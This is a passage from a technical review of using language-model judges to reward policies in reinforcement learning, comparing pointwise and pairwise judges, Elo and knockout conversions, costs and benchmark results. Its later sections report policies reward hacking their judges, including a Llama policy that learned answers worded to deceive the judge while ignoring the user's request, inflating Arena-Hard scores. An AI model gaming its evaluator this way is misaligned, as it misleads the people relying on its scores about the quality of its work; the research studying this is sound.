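Elo ratings, which come from chess, and Bradley-Terry scores can use any set of matches that connects the answers. The Bradley-Terry version finds the scores s that make the observed verdicts most likely:

maximize Σ log σ( s(winner) − s(loser) )

This is the same formula that trains a scalar reward model, but here it fits one number to each answer in a single group. When the judge has compared every pair once, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as their win rates and differ only in spacing. The four-answer example has no finite solution because A never lost, so raising its score always improves the fit. Developers can prevent this with a penalty on large scores.

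The usual Elo method instead adjusts two ratings after each match, so the order of the matches matters. In the same circle, with all ratings starting at 0 and the common step size of 32, if A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, the final ratings are −1.5 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.8 for C. These differences come only from the order of the matches, but GRPO's normalization turns the ratings into −1.41, +0.69 and +0.72. The policy therefore learns to avoid A, whereas it would have learned nothing if each answer had received 1/2.

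*Reward Reasoning Model* uses Elo ratings as rewards for GRPO. It compares each of eight answers with four randomly chosen opponents, which makes 32 matches. Eight answers form only 28 different pairs, so some matches must be repeats, and comparing every pair once would have taken fewer judge calls. Drawing four opponents per answer saves calls only in groups of ten or more answers.

### Labels for DPO

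DPO doesn't need a numerical score. The judge compares two answers, and the one it prefers becomes the chosen answer in a training pair. This takes one call per pair, or two if the developer wants to drop pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports training Qwen2.5-7B this way on 80,000 Tülu prompts, with labels from RRM-7B, RRM-32B or GPT-4o.

In DPO, a narrow win and an overwhelming one produce the same label. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three pairs initially cancel out, because each answer is chosen once and rejected once. The bigger limitation is that DPO works offline, so if the policy starts writing a new kind of bad answer, no label will cover it unless the developer collects new answers and runs the judge again.

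### Grading one answer at a time

Pointwise judges need no conversion, but the usual training data contains only comparisons. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore reward pointwise J1 only for ordering its two grades correctly. Grades of 3 and 2 earn the same reward as 9 and 1, so this training doesn't teach the judge what any particular grade means. *IRPM* (2026) also trains pointwise judges on pairs. It samples a group of judgments for the chosen answer and another for the rejected one, then bases the reward on how the two groups compare.

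Pointwise J1 can't have order bias, but it can give both answers the same grade. In the next table, ties and verdicts that change with the answers' order both count as errors.

| Judge | PPE Correctness, one order | PPE Correctness, both orders | Changed verdicts or ties | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise J1-8B | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8% | 42.0 |
| Pairwise J1-8B, consistency reward | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7% | 45.4 |
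| Pointwise J1-8B | 53.8 | 53.8 | 9.4% | 57.7 |
| Pairwise J1-70B | 72.9 | 61.2 | 21.9% | 60.0 |
| Pointwise J1-70B | 65.0 | 65.0 | 13.7% | 60.0 |

The pairwise judges look better when scored on one order of the answers, while the pointwise judges look better, or at least as good, when scored on both. On PPE Correctness, most of this disagreement comes from the scoring rule. If ties earn half a point, the pointwise judges score 58.5 and 71.9, while the pairwise judges average 58.8 and 72.6 over the two orders. Grading answers separately therefore lowers accuracy by less than a point on that benchmark.

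But on PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human votes, the pointwise 70B judge scores only 50.6 with one grade per answer, compared with 66.3 for the pairwise version. Averaging 32 grades per answer raises the pointwise judge's score to 65.1, which suggests that ties and noisy grades caused most of the gap.

J1's prompt allows grades with one decimal place, so finer scales evidently don't eliminate ties. Liu and colleagues use whole-number grades from 0 to 9, but take the expected score instead of the grade the judge writes:

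s = Σ x · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the judge assigns to grade x. Suppose the probabilities of grades 7, 8 and 9 are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one answer, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. If the judge gave only its most likely grade, both answers would get an 8. Their expected scores are 8.2 and 7.8, which separates them without another call to the judge.

When a judge reasons before scoring, these probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written. If different reasoning would have led to a 6, the expected score may not reflect that. Sampling several judgments, as J1 does, captures this uncertainty.

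### What the judging costs

| Conversion | Calls for n answers | Eight answers | Eight answers, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over all pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 28 | 56 |
| Separate anchor | n | 8 | 16 |
| One knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Seeded knockout | 2(n − 1) | 14 | 28 |
| Elo with four opponents drawn per answer | 4n | 32 | 64 |
| One pointwise grade | n | 8 | – |
| Average of 32 pointwise grades | 32n | 256 | – |

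In the Meta and Yale study, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware. Comparing every pair once requires 3.5 times as many calls, and each call includes two answers instead of one. Liu and colleagues therefore used pointwise judges for most of their experiments.

Even one of those runs, at 1,200 steps, took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, split evenly between the policy and the judge. A pairwise run with the same number of steps would take six times as long, or 30 days. One pass over the study's 117,000 prompts would require about 940,000 pointwise judgments or 3.3 million comparisons. The study's 8B pointwise judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per answer, so the pointwise pass alone would produce over 900 million tokens.

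Training time depends on more than the number of judge calls. Yang and colleagues report 11.5 hours for pointwise training and 88.6 hours for all pairs, 7.7 times as long. A single knockout took 59.7 hours, although it used one call fewer than pointwise grading. Each round of a knockout has to wait for the previous one, and the policies may also have written answers of different lengths.

### Conversions compared with the same judge

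To see whether the conversion affects the policy, Yang and colleagues kept the judge, policy and training data the same. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which searched the web and wrote long research reports. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted with criteria for each question but not trained as a judge. The scores are from Deep Research Bench, a test of such reports.

| Conversion | Calls per prompt | After first epoch | After second epoch |
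|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five variants | 8 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

The comparisons beat the average pointwise variant, but the best pointwise variant, which normalizes each criterion's reward separately, reached 50.7 after the second epoch, slightly above the win-rate method. *Tournament-GRPO* claims a 4.52-point gain over the strongest baseline, but that is its lead over the win-rate method. Its lead over the best pointwise variant is 4.38 points.

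Both figures use the best of ten tournament designs. The average of the ten is 51.8, only 1.2 points above win rates. Each result comes from a single training run, and scores rise and fall unpredictably as knockouts are added, which looks like noise. The same model served as judge in training and in the final test, so some of the gains may come from learning that judge's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of converting comparisons into rewards, using groups of eight answers. They trained a travel-planning agent built on Qwen3-8B and measured how often its answers beat stored reference answers on 250 requests, averaging the verdicts of two outside judges.

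| Conversion | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The order is plausible, since the methods with more comparisons generally do better. But each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so even the five-point gap between the anchor and all pairs could be due to chance. The improvement over the starting policy is much clearer. Seeding seems a reasonable way to halve the number of comparisons, though this test can't show that it works as well as comparing every pair.

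In the main experiment of *ArenaRL*, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with pointwise grades. Both methods used the same judge models, but the pairwise judge also received the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the pointwise judge received only the final answer. That extra information could account for some of the 25-point gap. The conversion method matters less when the goal is only to pick a finished answer. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the small advantage of comparing all pairs over a knockout on MATH shrank to 0.1 points when each comparison used eight votes.

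## What happens when these judges train a policy

Policies improved when the RRM judges supplied the rewards, but the RRM team didn't train any policies with a scalar reward model for comparison. A larger study from Meta and Yale compared judges that reason with judges that don't, all trained on grades from the same model. Policies trained with the best reasoning judges kept earning higher grades from that model, while policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned lower ones. But the high grades went to answers that deceived the model, so they are not evidence of better policies.

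### Experiments in the judge papers

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports training one policy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by reinforcement learning on questions from the WebInstruct dataset. RRM-32B compared the policy's answers, and GRPO used the resulting Elo ratings as rewards. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily during training. Both tests have answer keys, so the policy couldn't have raised its scores just by writing answers that appeal to a judge.

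The paper emphasizes that this training needed no reference answers. But some of RRM-32B's own training pairs contrast right and wrong solutions to questions from WebInstruct-verified, which has known answers and comes from the same source as the policy's questions. Information from those answers could have reached the policy through the judge. The judge is also more than four times as large as the policy and may have passed on knowledge that the policy lacked. The experiment shows that RRM's rewards can work, but it didn't include a policy trained on a scalar model's scores, so it can't show that RRM's rewards work better. In *R-Align*, Lai and colleagues trained a policy with RRM-32B and it collapsed, so good results with this judge may depend on the task or the training settings.

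The RRM paper reports Arena-Hard scores for the Qwen2.5-7B policies trained by DPO on Tülu prompts. Arena-Hard is a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.3 | 16.7 to 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 48.9 to 54.8 |
| RRM-7B | 53.8 | 52.1 to 55.7 |
| RRM-32B | 55.4 | 52.8 to 58.1 |

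GPT-4o's labels raised the score by 33.6 points, and RRM-32B's raised it by 37.1. If the reported intervals are 95% intervals, the 3.5-point difference is about 1.7 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. The similar results are not surprising, because GPT-4o had labeled 80,000 of RRM's training pairs, which were also built on Tülu prompts. No scalar model labeled the pairs, though one could have done so in a fraction of the time.

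Jiao and colleagues, who built BR-RM, argue that the quality of the reward usually matters more than its speed and that a noisy scalar model can destabilize training. They measure benchmark accuracy and speed but don't train a policy to test this argument. On two H100 GPUs, the 8B BR-RM takes 9.5 seconds per item, compared with 0.25 seconds for the scalar INF-ORM-70B. They expect asynchronous training, in which the policy keeps learning while the judge works, to hide the delay, though the judge would still need the same amount of computation.

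The case for the strongest scalar models has a similar weakness. Skywork-V2 beat the judges at ranking finished answers, but RewardBench 2's PPO runs predate it, so they don't show how well it trains a policy.

### A live test with shoppers

*E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with real users. The team works on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, and built a judge that compares two replies from a shopping assistant. For each request, the judge writes a list of weighted criteria, scores both replies on each criterion and adds up the weighted scores.

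The preference labels come largely from what shoppers did. In some pairs, one reply recommends the product the shopper later bought, and the other recommends a similar product the shopper had considered. In other pairs, a language model added a single flaw to one reply, such as a contradiction of a product fact. Annotators checked 500 of the resulting training examples and approved 94.2%.

The judge first learned to imitate a teacher model's evaluations. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO, using this reward:

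R = R(verdict) + λ × (average factual support for the judge's assessments)

A separate verifier checks the judge's written assessment of each reply under each criterion. It gives 1 if the visible evidence supports the assessment, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A judge that picks the right reply for made-up reasons therefore scores lower than one with sound reasons. The last stage of training focuses on pairs in which both replies meet the shopper's stated requirements. The 27B version picks the better reply in 87.4% of pairs on the team's own benchmark, seven points more than the strongest baseline.

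In a 14-day test on Taobao, an assistant trained with this judge raised the rate of effective shopping assistance by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33 points. This evidence is valuable because it comes from customers instead of another language model. However, the paper's abstract doesn't specify what reward, if any, was used to train the baseline assistant. If the baseline was the same assistant before this training, a scalar reward model trained on the same purchases might have produced similar gains.

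### The design of the Meta and Yale study

In the Meta and Yale study, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge throughout. It graded answers to prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data on a scale from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges to predict these grades, using the roughly 164,000 graded answers that remained after filtering. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. If a policy scores well with its training judge but badly with gpt-oss-120b, the training judge must have failed to reproduce the gold standard.

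All the smaller judges started from Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first. The non-reasoning judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned by imitation to output only a grade. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters because larger ones would have needed too much computation. They first learned to imitate both the reasoning and the grades of gpt-oss-120b, then trained with GRPO. The reward for a readable grade was

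r = 1 − (predicted grade − gold-standard grade)² / 81

and an unreadable output earned −1. A grade that is off by one earns 0.99 and a grade that is off by three earns 0.89, so the penalty for a moderate mistake is tiny compared with the penalty for bad formatting. That may help explain why the reinforcement-learning stage mostly improved formatting. Before it, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the text never stopped. Afterwards, fewer than 1% were.

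Liu and colleagues used the finished judges to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies. Each run used GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen in training. The judges stayed fixed throughout.

### Two kinds of judge, two kinds of curve

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the top grade of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their grades from gpt-oss-120b improved for a while and then fell, and by the end every one of these policies showed severe reward hacking. Larger judges generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it.

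A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, while training the Llama policy with the 14B judge. The policy's grades from gpt-oss-120b showed similar reward hacking at every strength.

Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also reached almost the highest possible reward from their own judges, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. Those grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

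The 1.7B reasoning judge did less well. Its policies' gold-standard grades peaked higher and then fell less than those of policies trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but they still fell, so reasoning alone was not enough to keep them rising.

### High scores for deceptive answers

Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the sudden improvement and found that the policy had learned to deceive its judge. They describe in most detail the answers from the Llama policy after 1,100 steps of training with the 4B reasoning judge. These answers didn't do what the user had asked, but their wording led the judge to grade them highly. The policy used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected.

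The judge's instructions already warned against answers written to manipulate the grade, because early experiments had produced some. After finding the new strategy, the team rewrote the instructions several times, with some changes aimed at it. But gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the strategy, even though OpenAI had trained the model with this general kind of manipulation in mind.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a later version of the benchmark used for the RRM policies. GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, which scores 50 by definition. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative-writing prompts and o3-mini for the 500 "hard" prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. The scores below include the benchmark's usual correction for style.

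| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

It would be very surprising if an 8B model wrote about as well as o3. Nemotron-70B, which is from the same Llama 3.1 family and has almost nine times as many parameters, scores 36.4 and 8.2. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, gave the pairwise-trained policy higher win rates than it gave its own answers. The style correction lowered that policy's scores from 99.2 and 97.2, but not by enough to reveal the problem.

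The policy trained with a pointwise judge did much worse on the hard prompts, at 39.1. The strategy of the policy trained with a pairwise judge may have carried over better because Arena-Hard also compares two answers. The judges also differed in size, so the format may not be the only cause. The policies built on Qwen models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting model.

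These results also make RRM's Arena-Hard scores harder to interpret, because a high score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that the answers are good. However, DPO on a fixed set of answers gives a policy much less chance to learn what makes a judge overrate an answer.

### Similar agreement, different policies

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge's grades agreed with those of gpt-oss-120b on 738 test examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

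alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical grades, disagreement is normally the squared difference between two grades. Agreement scores are multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The next table shows these scores alongside how the grades gpt-oss-120b gave the policies changed.

| Judge | How it learned | Agreement | Outcome for the policies |
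|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | imitation of grades | 87.82 | severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | imitation of grades | 89.72 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | grades kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | grades kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | reward hacking |
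| 8B, reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | reward hacking |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | distillation from shorter reasoning | 85.99 | mixed, below the full 8B judge |
| 8B, brief reasoning | distillation from very short reasoning | 79.88 | more severe reward hacking |

The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b 1.9 points more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained with it ended up with much lower grades. A gap that small on 738 examples could be due to chance. But even if the two judges were equally good on this test, their scores would not have predicted that grades would eventually fall with one judge and keep rising with the other.

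The judge with the highest agreement in the table also led to reward hacking. gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14B judge used it both in its own training and when grading the policy. Rubrics raised an untrained Qwen3-14B's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but they added only 1.9 points after training and didn't stop the policies from exploiting the judge.

Three judges had agreement scores within 0.05 points of each other but led to different results in training. The standard 4B reasoning judge led to rising grades, the 8B judge trained by reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking, and the 8B judge with medium-length reasoning led to something in between. This is stronger evidence against relying on a fixed test set than the low correlations in studies of many reward models, because the policies, prompts and evaluator are the same here.

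For pairwise judges, the judge that did better on the test set also produced the higher-scoring policy. After training, the 8B reasoning judge chose the same answer as gpt-oss-120b in 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning version. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with gpt-oss-120b, while the other policy showed severe reward hacking. But the reasoning judge made only about half as many errors on the test set, so the results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison with the Llama policy only, because win-rate rewards need so many pairwise judgments.

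### What reinforcement learning added

The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone started from the same Qwen3 models and used the same gold-standard grades, but were not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. At 4B, leaving out the distillation stage reduced agreement by only 0.8 points. The policies trained with these judges nevertheless behaved like those trained with non-reasoning judges, earning high rewards from the judge in training and low grades from gpt-oss-120b.

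A reasoning judge trained with GRPO on correct labels can therefore match the gold standard almost as well as its distilled counterpart and still be easy to exploit in ways that the gold standard can detect. This matters for judges such as J1 and JudgeLRM, which were trained without distillation from a stronger judge. RRM is less comparable because its base model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

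A reasoning model without judge training didn't work well either. Policies trained with the original Qwen3-4B as the judge quickly earned higher rewards from it, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b improved only slightly.

The length of the copied reasoning also seemed to matter. The 8B judge wrote an average of 982 tokens when it learned from gpt-oss-120b's most thorough reasoning, 200 when it learned from medium-length reasoning, and 43 when it learned from brief reasoning. Policies did better with the medium-length judge than with the brief one, especially the policy built on Qwen2.5, and better still on average with the longest reasoning. However, the brief judge had only 125,000 training examples, compared with about 165,000 for each of the others, and agreement also rose with length, so the length of the reasoning may not be the only cause of the improvement.

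Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning and that supervising the process may matter more than supervising the outcome. The deceptive answers suggest another explanation. A small judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also learn to make the same mistakes. A policy that exploits those mistakes would then raise its scores from both models. A judge trained only on grades would make different mistakes, so a policy that exploits them would score lower with gpt-oss-120b.

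If this explanation is right, distillation made the small judge a closer copy of the evaluator without making it better at recognizing useful answers. GPT-4.1 also rated the Llama policy's answers highly, so it must share some of gpt-oss-120b's blind spots. But the experiment would have favored the distilled judges under either explanation, because gpt-oss-120b supplied both the reasoning they copied and the final grades.

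Developers rarely have that arrangement. When people are the final evaluators, nobody can record their full reasoning and train a judge to imitate it. RM-R1, for instance, learned from reasoning by Claude and o3, but most of its preference labels came from other sources. It is uncertain whether human users would judge that a policy trained with such a judge keeps improving.

### What the comparison leaves open

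The non-reasoning judges in this study differed from the usual scalar reward models in that they kept the layer that predicts words and learned to write a grade from 0 to 9, without a Bradley-Terry loss. Like scalar models, though, they scored an answer after a single pass over it, and the score used was the expected grade, which can take any value between 0 and 9. A Bradley-Terry model could therefore plausibly have similar weaknesses. But a model trained on comparisons may make different errors from one trained on grades, so the results can't be applied directly to Skywork-V2 or INF-ORM.

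The quality of the training data could also matter, since the judges learned from answers by a pool of other models and saw no examples of what a policy writes after hundreds of steps of optimization. Both kinds of judge might stay reliable for longer if developers regularly collected the policy's new answers during training, had people label them and used them to update the judge. Liu and colleagues recommend work on related measures, including training judges on adversarial answers, changing prompts and rubrics as training proceeds, and combining several judges. Their experiments used one fixed judge for each policy, so they don't show which of these measures would work.

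The largest omission is human ratings. Language models did all the grading, apart from the researchers' inspection of examples. A drop in gpt-oss-120b's grades is reasonable evidence that a policy has become worse, because deception had failed and the answers had few other merits. A rise is much weaker evidence of improvement. The policies may have improved in the slow phase before the deceptive strategy took over, and a developer who stopped there might have had a useful model. Human ratings of checkpoints from both kinds of run could show whether reasoning judges have an advantage at that stage.

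### Judges tested with an answer key

Experiments in mathematics don't need a gold-standard judge, because an answer key shows whether the policy has improved. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judges were ordinary language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They saw the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and had to say immediately whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No".

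Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and policy. Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points (about one standard error) in any of them, but the judges accepted more and more answers. The next table shows the 0.5B policy at the start and after 150 steps. AUC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Policy's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | Fooled fraction |
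|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |

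The fooled fraction measures how far the judge's errors grew:

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

Here F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start, and F is the share it accepted between steps 101 and 150. For the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the share rose from 16% to 47%, a little over a third of the possible increase from 16% to 100%.

As a control, Wang trained the same policies with rewards from the answer key. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards were the problem for this policy. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. The short training may therefore partly explain why it didn't improve with a judge, but not why its accuracy collapsed with the weakest judges.

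The exploited errors were often ordinary. In one solution, every step is right except the last, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1. A judge that redid the sum before answering would probably have caught the mistake. Wang's judges had no opportunity to reason and no training as judges, so we can't infer much from these results about how well a judge like RM-R1 would resist exploitation.

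More accurate judges were fooled less. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Agreement was a poor guide in the Meta and Yale study, but Liu and colleagues measured it on answers from other models, while Wang measured accuracy on answers from the policy that was about to be trained. Wang's judges also differed more widely in quality. A test on the policy's own answers may separate good judges from bad ones even when a general benchmark doesn't.

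Wang also examined whether a judge is safer when it is much more capable than the policy. The fooled fraction reached one half after roughly 26 steps when the 0.5B policy trained against the 3B Qwen judge, compared with roughly 90 steps when the 1.5B policy trained against the 7B one, even though the gap was larger in the first combination. This suggests that pairing a weak judge with an even weaker policy gives little protection. With only 12 combinations, however, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy.

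Accuracy doesn't fully explain the fooled fraction either. The OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B judges were almost equally accurate at the start (AUCs of 0.829 and 0.842), but their fooled fractions reached 0.85 and 0.67.
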